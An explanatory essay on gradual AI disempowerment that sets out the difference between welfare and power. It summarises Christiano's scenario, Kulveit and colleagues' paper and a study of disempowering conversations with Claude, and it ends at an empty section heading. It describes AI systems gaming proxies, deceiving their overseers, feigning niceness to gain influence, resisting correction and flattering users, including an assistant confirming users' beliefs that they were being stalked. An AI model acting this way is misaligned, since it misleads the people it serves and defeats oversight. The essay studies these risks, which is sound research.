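# Comfort without power in accounts of gradual AI failure

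## How welfare and power differ, and what a slow AI failure is

A slow AI failure is a loss of human control over AI-run systems that builds up over years, with no single moment of takeover. It is one of two main accounts of how AI could end badly for humanity. In the better-known account, a very capable AI system, or several acting together, outwits the people meant to supervise it and seizes power quickly. In the slow one, companies, ministries and media hand work to AI because it does the work better or for less money. Each handover looks sensible when it happens, but after enough of them, human decisions no longer determine much that matters.

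Some accounts of gradual AI failure end in hunger or extinction. Others end with people who are healthy, housed and entertained, possibly richer than anyone now alive, but who have no say in where their civilisation is heading. Writers disagree about whether this comfortable ending is a catastrophe, a fair bargain or a stage on the way to something worse. Their dispute is hard to follow without separating welfare, which is how well people's lives go, from power, which is how far people can shape what happens. The two have usually gone together.

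### Sudden takeover and slow failure

Discussion of catastrophic AI risk developed around the idea of a sudden disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes this usage to question it, and describes accumulative risk as an alternative. In this account, harms that people usually treat as matters of AI ethics or social policy, each too small to threaten humanity, add up until they cross a critical threshold.

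Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the central statement of the slow picture in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of which appeared the same year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. By disempowered they mean that humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Their argument does not require an AI system that wants power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because those institutions could not run without people. Once AI does the jobs better, institutions no longer need people, and a company or government that keeps humans involved on principle loses ground to rivals that do not. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a partly sceptical response, likens this to Paul Christiano's earlier story of humanity "going out with a whimper".

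*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that the process is gradual only compared with the standard takeover story and might still take just a few years. A slow build-up can also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until one critical event triggers the catastrophe.

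Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a usable test for when handing authority to AI counts as failure. On the path through disaster, a hazard spreads, escapes intervention, damages civilisation and then defeats recovery. On the path to permanent disempowerment, which involves no disaster, consequential authority passes to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, and then the realistic means of getting it back disappear. Each step needs its own evidence, and delegation by itself establishes only the first. A country that lets AI assess its taxes, and could return the job to human officials next year, has only delegated. If nobody remains who knows how to do the job, and no institution has the authority to order the change, the country has lost the realistic means of taking the job back. They add that permanent disempowerment is possible even if people survive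 and prosper.

### Welfare and power

Welfare is how well people's lives go. Health, income, safety and satisfaction are the easiest parts to measure, and some philosophical views also include friendship, achievement or running one's own life. Power, or influence, is the ability to shape outcomes. A slow AI failure mainly puts collective power at risk, meaning humanity's ability to steer its economy, states and culture.

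*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. This definition puts less weight on commanding other things than on achieving one's goals. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry. The condition about foregone conclusions matters most for people who have welfare without power. If an automated service delivers dinner every evening, whatever the diner does or asks for, the diner eats well but, on this definition, has no control over eating.

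The economist Amartya Sen's influential capability approach makes welfare and power harder to separate, because it judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses the same idea to measure power as a person's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. If being able to do things is part of a good life, then anyone who loses power loses some welfare by definition. A comfortable but powerless person is then comfortable only in a narrower sense: healthy, safe, solvent and content. Both this narrower comfort and deprivation can occur with or without influence.

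| | With influence | Without influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Comfortable** | A salaried worker in a rich democracy, whose employer needs her skills and whose government needs her taxes and her vote | A king whose role has shrunk to that of a figurehead: he has a palace, an income and good doctors, and no decision waits on him |
| **Deprived** | Munitions workers on wartime rations, hungry and in danger, whose strike would stop the guns | A family that cannot afford food or rent, in an economy with no use for its labour and under a state that does not answer to it |

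The salaried worker's influence is mostly ordinary. One example in Kulveit and colleagues is buying coffee, since each purchase nudges the economy towards producing what the buyer wants. The munitions workers have influence for a reason that recurs in the same paper. States needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even very poor people had something to withhold.

The example of the king comes from David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. Duvenaud asks how monarchs who once owned everything ended up with so little room to manoeuvre. He compares them to the English aristocracy, who held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution and still mostly missed out on the new wealth, though nobody deposed them. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI and economics, uses the same aristocrats to support the opposite conclusion.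 In a comment under Kulveit's 2025 forum post announcing the paper, he points out that their class lost relative power, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and few people now regret the change. The two accounts are compatible because Duvenaud is describing the aristocrats' power and Barnett their welfare.

### Whose power, power for what, and how much

"Humans lose power" can mean several things, and people can lose one kind of power without losing another. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes power over others from power to do things. One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do what they would not otherwise have done. This need not harm anybody. For example, a good basketball coach decides who trains how and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Bales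 calls power over someone domination only when it is illegitimate. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, above all those that go into building a good life.

AI systems gaining power does not by itself mean that humans lose it. Bales argues that only power over others necessarily leaves someone else with less. If an AI system dominates people, then people are dominated. Power to do things can grow without anyone losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain years in which to pursue their own plans. The argument that power-seeking AI systems will disempower humans confuses these two kinds of power. It expects AI systems with goals to gather power because power helps with almost any goal, but this is a reason to expect them to gather power to do things. The conclusion that humans will therefore lose power follows only for power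 over others.

People could still lose power. AI systems could acquire limited resources, such as land or easily mined minerals, and leave less for people. They could also use their capabilities to remake the world in ways that suit people badly, or to gain control over people. Bales holds that each of these routes needs its own argument. Conversely, Chin and colleagues observe that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

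Besides domination, Bales names two other losses, one of welfare and the other of power. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to feed and house themselves, form friendships and make a meaningful daily life, so it directly threatens their comfort. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and people could live comfortably despite it. Bales thinks even AI power over people need not make their lives worse. Wealthy AI systems might hire humans, which could improve the workers' lives, and might guard against human interference by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do.

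He is writing about takeover, though, and assumes that AI systems seek power, obtain it and do not care about human flourishing. He thinks systems with narrow, short-term goals would have little reason to take charge of civilisation. In a footnote, he allows that many such systems might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, but he sets aside this possibility, which is the slow failure. His categories still describe where people could end up after a slow failure, but his arguments about what AI systems would want do not apply, because a slow failure does not depend on them wanting to take control.

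Power also differs by who holds it. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to an entity and a level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. A single voter has almost no chance of deciding a national election, yet the electorate decides it. AI could increase individual power while collective power collapses. Someone with an excellent AI assistant might start a business, learn a language and contest an unfair bill, all with less help than before, in a country where no majority could any longer change how the economy runs.

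Studies of individual users therefore measure something different from society-wide disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in single conversations between people and AI assistants, and defines it by outcomes rather than capacities. Someone who submits a public comment that misstates their own values, after an assistant helped with it, counts as disempowered in that situation, even though they could have written a faithful one. The society-wide worry is about whether people acting together still have the capacity to change course if they want to. Many individual episodes might contribute to a collective loss of that capacity, but finding them in chat transcripts is not evidence that humanity has lost it.

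Finally, an amount of power differs from a share of it. Suppose the world economy grows a hundredfold while the part that humans direct falls from all of it to 5 percent. Humans then direct five times the resources they had before. They could build more hospitals, but they would be weaker than before in an auction for land, a lobbying campaign or a war, because their rivals' resources would have grown far more.

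### One word for opposite outcomes

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and make the distinction separately for the economy, culture and the state. Under relative disempowerment, people's living standards stay the same or rise while their share of influence shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, or can no longer take any part in decisions.

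The definitions of relative and absolute disempowerment use two scales, welfare and power, although the names suggest a single scale from mild to severe. Absolute disempowerment mixes the two scales by including both people who cannot meet their basic needs and people compared to cattle, "fed and housed" by systems they neither understand nor influence. These groups have little in common in welfare terms, and the second might live better than some relatively disempowered people whose incomes have only held steady.

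Grouping the hungry with the fed makes sense if people without influence cannot count on staying fed, and the authors think a global and permanent loss of influence could plausibly lead to extinction. But that is a prediction about how long comfort would last, and it is hard to test, or even to notice, when the label already assumes it.

Usage also varies elsewhere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites a scenario of gradual disempowerment when it models gradual loss of control, and its pathway begins with AI displacing workers and ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as compatible with material prosperity. Two readers could therefore agree that gradual disempowerment is likely while one expects poverty and the other prosperity.

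The clearest exchange on this ambiguity concerns the philosopher Leonard Dung's argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. This includes extinction, which he thinks is the most likely form. If humanity survives, he compares its position to that of chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on human goals that they have almost no way to influence. Because the definition concerns only power, a chimpanzee in a well-run sanctuary counts as just as disempowered as one in a shrinking forest.

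Barnett objected in April 2024, in the discussion beneath Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a forum post that introduced Dung's paper. He wrote that the definition fails to separate a future in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high living standard and are generally treated well from one in which AIs keep humans in perpetual poverty and oppression. Barnett considers the prosperous future acceptable and more or less the default, and the oppressive one much worse and less likely. In his view, the argument shows only that something in this broad range could happen, but it seems alarming because the range includes the oppressive future.

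Dung conceded that he could have explained the notion more clearly, and said he meant the oppressive future or extinction. He considered both conclusions significant but saw important ethical differences between them. He added that the ambiguity affects only one premise of his argument, that a misaligned AI able to disempower humanity would try to do so. Someone who expects AIs to compromise with humans should think the prosperous future much more likely than the oppressive one.

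The reply settles what Dung meant, but his definition as written still covers the comfortable case. Barnett's contrast is also incomplete, because his prosperous future specifies humans' share of income and level of welfare but not whether they could still govern themselves. Switzerland earns less than 1% of world income and runs its own affairs. With 1% of world income, humanity might likewise keep its own laws, land and courts, or it might live well at the discretion of AI systems it cannot overrule. Its standard of living would be the same in either case, at least for a while.

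## The 2019 account: people get what is measured

Governments and companies learn how well people live mostly from figures such as incomes, crime statistics and survey answers. The 2019 forum post *What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes what could happen once AI systems become very good at improving figures like these. Christiano assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what the people using them want. He also assumes that progress is gradual enough for AI to spread through business and government before any single system could take over. Part I describes a slow failure, and Part II describes the sudden breakdown that may follow.

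### How proxies work and then come apart

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages on Bob and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and use it to find what would win his vote. Both methods suit any goal whose success can be measured quickly. Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, meaning whether her victory would help create the society he wants. Trial and error is little use here, because the friend won't learn the result in time to correct the next attempt. The friend has to understand why one choice would turn out better than the other.

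Christiano calls the campaigner's goal easy to measure and the friend's goal hard to measure. Similarly, lowering reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try a great many strategies and keep whatever scores well. Today, what people think and say about the future they want strongly influences where society goes. Christiano expects that influence to weaken relative to reasoning honed by trial and error, until the measurable goals of powerful systems set society's direction.

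People would try to harness these systems by giving them measurable proxies for what they want, such as profit for value to customers, or few complaints for safe streets. A proxy works at first because the obvious way to improve it is to deliver what people want. A police department told to cut complaints might start by catching burglars. A wider search turns up other methods, such as a complaint form that takes an hour to fill in, or an app that reassures people whatever happens on their street. In Christiano's story, the police eventually create a false sense of security, hide their failures, suppress complaints and coerce citizens. Corporations eventually make most of their profits by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.

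A milder version has already happened without advanced AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that influences officers' promotion and pay. Cities became much safer at first. Later, officers under-reported crime to keep one number down, and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to keep another number up. In New York, reported crime was down 80 percent in one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough. If they are right, residents were safer, but only half of the reported fall in crime was real.

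For a while, people can keep up by noticing abuses, improving the proxies and banning the worst tactics. As the systems grow more complex, this repair work also becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people hand it to AI. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to find proxies that have gone wrong. The ministry has to judge that system by some measure, such as the number of abuses it reports fixing, and a capable enough system can raise this number without fixing much. Eventually the systems running the economy and the state also resist large reforms because, as Clarke explains, switching them off or changing their goals would lower the scores they pursue.

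Christiano doubts that people would ever agree that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, much of the public vaguely senses that something has, but the reforms they push for are mostly misdirected. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectuals stay divided because the changes resemble familiar problems, such as corporate lobbying. They can also reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

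### Satisfied in surveys, rich on paper

Two of Christiano's pairs concern whether people in such a world would be well off. The first contrasts reported life satisfaction with a good life. Surveys often ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. A government that wanted a higher average could shorten commutes and treat depression. It could also lower people's expectations, surround them with stories of others who are worse off, or run the survey during a holiday. Respondents might answer sincerely in every case, so checking for lies would not separate the good methods from the bad ones. That would require knowing why people gave their answers. A system that learns only from the average will use whichever method is easiest. Philosophers disagree about whether contentment produced by the bad methods is worth anything, but even someone who thinks it is would want to know whether theirs was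 produced that way.

The second pair contrasts wealth on paper with effective control over resources. Suppose an investor owns shares worth a billion dollars and wants to reduce malaria in one region. She cannot inspect the clinics herself, so she relies on advisors, who are AI systems or depend on them. If they keep their contract by satisfying her, a convincing report serves them as well as a working clinic and may cost less. Christiano imagines investors like her owning ever more profitable companies while their advisors manipulate them into believing they have had an impact. A figurehead king can at least see that decisions are made without him, but this investor thinks she is steering part of the world, and her account balance makes this seem true.

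Her house and her doctors may still be excellent despite the manipulation. She can tell whether her house is warm and her food is good, but when she spends money to change something far away, she depends on reports. Most people also depend on reports to judge many parts of their own welfare, including how safe their city is and whether their pension fund is sound.

### Why good figures stop being evidence

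Some of the comfort in the story is real. Christiano writes that "people really will be getting richer for a while", which is one reason thoughtful observers cannot agree that anything is wrong. But he also lists appearing prosperous among the easily measured goals that the system pursues. The longer the process runs, the less anyone can infer from signs of prosperity, because the system would produce them whether or not people were better off.

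Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that people's lives are going well or badly. Without manipulation, high reported satisfaction might occur 90 percent of the time when lives are going well and 30 percent of the time when they are going badly. Seeing a high score should then raise the observer's confidence that lives are going well from 50 to 75 percent. If AI systems push the score up regardless of how lives are going, a high score might occur 95 percent of the time in both cases, and seeing one should leave the observer at 50 percent. The high score is then not evidence that lives are going well or badly, so it is a mistake to read rising satisfaction as proof of either success or manipulation.

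| | Early in the story | Late in the story |
|---|---|---|
| **Income** | People really do get richer | The system works to make the country appear prosperous, so the figures no longer settle the matter |
| **Goods and services** | Companies profit by selling things people value | Companies profit mainly by manipulation, extortion and theft |
| **Safety** | Complaints fall because there is less crime | Complaints fall because people feel falsely secure or cannot complain |
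| **Government help** | New laws deal with real problems | New laws seem to help, and people lose the ability to perceive the problems |
| **Influence through wealth** | Owners can use their profits to change things | Advisors persuade owners that they have changed things |

The late column does not imply that people are poor. Christiano never gives a date at which incomes stop rising, and readers have drawn different conclusions about daily life in his world. In a comment on a critique of the post, one reader imagined a version of Part I in which everyone alive leads a great life but has little control over the future. This reader had described that version to about six other people interested in AI safety, all of whom had instead thought life would be worse than it is today.

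Clarke sets out four possibilities. In the worst, humans become far weaker than AI systems and slowly go extinct. In another, people are free of disease and ageing but spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds. In the third, life is better than now, but human values are only one force among many and humanity can use just 1 percent of the resources it might otherwise have had. In the last, people corrected the proxies until the proxies captured much of what matters, and life is much better than now. Clarke thinks Christiano had something like the third in mind, but does not see why it should be the most likely. Christiano's story leaves open which would follow, because how well people live depends on how closely the final proxies track welfare, and the story establishes only that the match is imperfect.

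### How Part II ends the comfortable phase

In Part I, AI systems pursue poor goals that people gave them. In Part II, some systems seek influence for its own sake. Christiano argues that training could produce such systems by accident, because it keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence would perform well to get more responsibility. Selecting the systems that seem nicest does not reliably remove influence-seeking, since seeming nice is then the best way to gain influence. He does not know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

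Influence-seeking systems make life more comfortable at first. They provide useful services, give reasonable policy advice and try to help people feel happy, because they gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. A few fail visibly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People fix these small failures, so they may not get a warning large enough to justify an expensive response.

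The comfort lasts while influence-seeking systems still gain by cooperating. Eventually people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a few failures, which worsen the disruption and cause more failures. Influence-seeking systems now gain more by competing for control of what comes afterwards than by continuing to serve people. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. He also describes a quieter ending, in which generals or ministers give an order, nothing happens, and the systems they would use to respond do not obey them either. In both endings, people were comfortable because the systems had a reason to keep them so, and their comfort did not show how long that reason would last.

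### Is Part I likely?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (December 2019), a forum post, raised three objections to the slow part of the account, none of which its writer considered decisive. The first is that people apply a new technique widely, notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. For example, in the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way of solving a large class of optimization problems, and then used it to plan his own diet. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several rounds later he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

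One reply was that the analogy fails on scale, because Part I concerns a world in which AI runs most of the economy, perhaps over 90 percent, and there is no historical precedent for that. Another was that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, which he could ignore, whereas a deployed AI system acts before anyone has checked the result. The vinegar was also an obvious error, but Christiano's story is about errors that look like successes, such as falling complaints. The case shows that people reject answers they can see are bad, which is little evidence of how they treat answers that look good.

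The second objection was that machine learning was already widespread by the end of the 2010s, yet there was no clear sign of Part I unfolding. Defenders pointed to biased algorithms, since nobody can directly measure whether a classifier is fair. They also pointed to social media. Clarke cites a claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that algorithms trained to maximise clicks make users' views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. If Russell is right, this is a small example of Part I, but on its own it would show only that one industry chose a bad proxy.

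The third objection was that reliance on measurable goals is only one of machine learning's weaknesses. Machine learning also needs huge datasets and struggles with cause and effect, and someone could tell a story of disaster about each of these. The best reply was that progress will probably remove the other weaknesses. The commenter who made it also expected AI systems to learn to do what people mean, and said only that this was the most likely thing to go wrong. The defence therefore depends on a forecast that training AI systems to have good intentions will remain harder than training them to score well.

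Economists have for decades studied a related problem, agency failure, in which someone paid to act for another person serves other ends. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that Christiano's fear does not fit the findings of this research. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) quotes Christiano's answer. Unless conflict breaks out, he wrote, AI leaves humans worse off only relative to AI systems, or to people who use those systems well, and probably makes humans richer in absolute terms. He still sees a problem because people care about their "fraction of influence over the future" as well as their short-term wealth.

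This answer changes the argument. In the original story, people lose control because AI systems deceive and manipulate them. In the answer, they could lose it without any deception because others grow richer faster, which later writers call relative disempowerment. One respondent objected that the essay was plainly about agents who mislead the people they work for, and that fear of falling behind in relative wealth is very old. The two mechanisms can operate together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. They also have different implications for welfare, since people's income figures can be accurate if they lose control only by falling behind.

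Clarke thinks the original post leaves unclear why people would not change course once they noticed the proxies failing, and suggests five reasons. Companies and governments that hold back lose ground to rivals. Powerful people who benefit from the systems capture the regulators. The good figures make it hard to agree that there is a problem. Society comes to depend on the systems and forgets how to do their work. Finally, the systems resist attempts to change course.

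Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. The Māori were the only people there in 1769. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and any tribe that refused to buy guns was at the mercy of those that did. In 1848, over 30 percent of the country was sold for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. When British interests diverged from those of the Māori, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had substantial control over the country's future. The example shows that real gains can contribute to a group's loss of power, since each sale made sense to the tribe that made it. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because the British were a rival people with their own plans for the land, which is closer to Part II than to Part I.

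### What conversations with Claude can show

The 2019 critic asked for evidence, and researchers can now measure one part of the story. Millions of people ask AI assistants for advice and rate the answers, so researchers can check whether people like conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and one co-author worked at Anthropic when the paper came out. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

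The researchers looked for three dangers: that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. One AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each danger in the rest from none to severe. On a test set, over 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of the human ratings. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next, the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm.

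Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 percent in software development. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that conspirators were stalking them, passed judgment on their partners, or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. The users mostly asked for this and seldom objected.

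Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When the transcript suggested that harm had already occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave low ratings, which is unsurprising because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify them. Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings.

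This is Christiano's distinction on a small scale. Thumbs-up ratings are easy to measure, and they reflected the harm when the consequences came quickly and users traced them to the advice, but not when users never found out that they were wrong. A company that trained its assistant on these ratings alone would reward some of the conversations that misled people.

The evidence that companies are doing this is weaker. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such replies much. The user ratings are also limited evidence, because people who leave feedback are not typical users, they rate whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. They may have liked the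 warmth of a conversation and not noticed the flattery. In the same data, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this came from a change in the assistant, its users or the kind of person who leaves feedback.

At 100 million conversations a day, the study's rate of severe belief distortion would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. If thousands of people adopt different false beliefs about their neighbours, the errors may largely cancel out in an election, but they will not if one assistant nudges millions of people towards the same error. The study counted distortions in individual conversations but did not measure whether they share a direction, which is what would matter for collective power.

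Sharma and colleagues suggest another link. Before AI systems replace people outright, teams of people and AI assistants will probably outcompete people working alone. If the work of these teams reflects their members' values less faithfully, the economy and culture will increasingly drift away from what people want, even though each product has a person's name on it. The study did not test this hypothesis, since it examined single conversations and did not follow people over time.

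They also note that society-wide disempowerment could happen with or without such distortions. A worker whose labour nobody needs may understand the situation perfectly and still be unable to change it. Low rates of distortion therefore offer little reassurance about that danger. To test Christiano's larger claim, researchers would have to study whether institutions such as police forces and regulators can still replace a proxy they discover is bad, how long this takes, and whether people can check the replacement without relying on the system it is supposed to measure.

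## How incomes can rise while the human share of the economy falls

People could lose control of the economy even if every figure about their incomes were accurate. Christiano's 2019 story relies on AI systems that score well on a measure while neglecting what it is meant to track. The economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* does not need this assumption. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer production mainly by earning and spending most of the money. AI could end that arrangement even as people grew richer.

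### How earning and spending steer production

In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces in a year. The country's labour share, the fraction of output that pays for work, has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. So people do most of the work and buy most of the output. A café opens because customers want coffee and can pay for it, and most can pay because an employer wants their labour. The farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who supply the coffee mostly act in their own interest.

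People also steer the economy on purpose, through boycotts, strikes, donations and refusals to work in industries they dislike. AI labour would weaken these methods. A strike achieves little if the employer can operate without the strikers, and a company that few people want to work for could use AI instead. But Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned influence of ordinary earning and spending matters more.

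Earlier machines left people with other work to do. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sums are worth doing. AI may come to do both, and employers would have reasons to let it. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay payroll contributions and meet safety rules for human staff, but face few such requirements for AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which makes the replacement easier.

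The paper illustrates such a path with a wage curve that rises for some years, while certain tasks still need people, then collapses shortly before automation is complete. The curve draws on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who find in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that wages stay high as long as labour remains scarce relative to capital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the cognitive work people do.) Early wage growth is therefore weak evidence that wages will stay high.

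Even if wages collapsed, people could live on dividends, government transfers or a universal basic income. They would then be relatively disempowered, keeping their purchasing power but controlling a shrinking share of the economy's resources. Eventually, almost all economic activity might consist of building computing infrastructure and running calculations for purposes that matter to no human.

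### A model with two growth rates

A simple calculation shows how incomes can rise while the human share of the economy falls. An economy produces 100 units of output a year. Humans direct 90 of them, meaning they decide what those units are for by buying, investing or voting. AI systems direct the other 10. The human part grows 2 percent a year and the AI part 20 percent. After *t* years, human-directed output is 90 × 1.02ᵗ, AI-directed output is 10 × 1.20ᵗ, and the human share is the first figure divided by the sum of both.

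| Year | Human-directed output | AI-directed output | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 10 | 110 | 62 | 172 | 64% |
| 20 | 134 | 383 | 517 | 26% |
| 30 | 163 | 2,374 | 2,537 | 6% |

Human income rises 81 percent over the thirty years and never falls. With a steady population, average income rises by the same proportion. AI-directed output overtakes human-directed output during the fourteenth year, with no noticeable effect on anyone's income that year.

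The change matters most to whoever decides what to produce next. Between years 29 and 30, human-directed output grows by about 3 units and AI-directed output by about 396, so less than 1 percent of the new demand would come from people. A company choosing where to build a factory could neglect them without hostility, much as companies today seldom design products for very small markets.

How far the human share falls depends on the gap between the growth rates of human income and AI-directed output. If human income grew 10 percent a year, people would be 17 times as rich after thirty years, but their share would still fall to about 40 percent. If AI-directed output grew only 5 percent a year and human income 2 percent, people would still direct 79 percent of the economy after the same period.

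Both rates are illustrative, and the 20 percent rate might not last thirty years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If AI-directed growth dropped to 2 percent after year 15, the human share would stop falling at about 44 percent. The calculation also assumes that a unit buys as much in year 30 as in year 0, which might not be true if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy.

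### Real prosperity, and the figures that would miss the change

The 163 units in the last row are food, housing and medicine that people receive. This is the main difference from the 2019 account, in which AI systems eventually work to make a country look prosperous, so good figures stop being evidence of good lives. Here a statistician could confirm the income figures by visiting homes and hospitals. Rising income would remain good evidence that people are materially better off, but it would not be evidence of how much influence they have, because human income also rises in an economy where humans direct everything.

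Total growth would also look excellent, rising from 3.8 percent a year to nearly 19 percent by year 30. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the term "Ghost GDP" for a related gap between growth in measured output and growth in the income that people consume from. In the calculation above, total output outgrows human income by about 2 percentage points in the first year and nearly 17 in the last. The paper studies a nearer-term danger, in which consumers cannot afford what AI produces, and it assumes that falling incomes outweigh falling prices. If companies passed on their savings from AI as lower prices, consumers would gain more than their incomes suggest.

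Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure an AI share of GDP, separate from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. The labour share alone would be misleading. If everyone stopped working and lived on dividends from fully automated companies, it would be zero, but people might still direct everything those companies produced.

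### What AI-directed output requires

Automation by itself does not create AI-directed output. Even if robots do all the work in a factory, the owner still owns the output and decides what to do with the proceeds. A completely automated economy could also serve people. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes adjusting production to raise consumption, weighted by price, so that people's purchases would guide what gets made. This would work only for people with money to spend, and the wishes of the rich would count for more.

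The AI column in the table requires AI systems to decide how income is used, either because they own it or because its human owners do not really control it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) lists several ways this could happen. A legislature might give AI systems legal personhood, or a company might let its AI make agreements on its behalf to win market share. AI systems might also act through human front men, or illegally. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a modest version, in which machines email a newsletter to subscribers while automated payments and contracts keep the business running indefinitely without human oversight.

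Income could also belong to people on paper while an AI system spends it on something else. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, defends "A-corps", companies that AI systems run and humans own, against the charge that they would speed up disempowerment. It argues that human owners will not be inclined to let an AI spend company assets on its own whims, and that people can still vote and regulate. The owner's self-interest is a real safeguard if the owner can tell a whim from a sound investment, but a much weaker one if only another AI system can.

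AI-directed output must also grow, which requires machines that can expand production without human workers. Growth of 20 percent a year is hard to imagine without them. In the past, extra machines were of little use without people to run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that capable AI and dexterous robots would remove this limit, since they could extract materials, assemble more robots, and build factories and chip plants.

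In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when this expansion can finance itself. They call that point breakaway, when income from machines and AI labour yields enough saving to maintain the system and keep extending it. Before then, part of the investment comes from workers' savings, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can destroy its own funding. Further automation can strengthen breakaway even if it lowers total output, provided it moves enough income from workers to the owners of machines and AI. Their model assumes that people save a fixed fraction of each kind of income, and it does not require any AI to own anything. But breakaway would remove one source of human leverage, because workers could no longer slow automation by withholding their savings.

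Growiec and colleagues describe the combined result as a dual economy. Humans and AI systems both accumulate capital, the AI systems respect human property, and the AI part of the economy outgrows the human part until the human share approaches zero. In their equations, AI-owned capital affects a country's people the same way foreign-owned capital does, because the profits go elsewhere. Inequality among humans might even decline, because AI systems would collect profits that would otherwise go to a few rich people.

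### Davidson's objection: the owners are human

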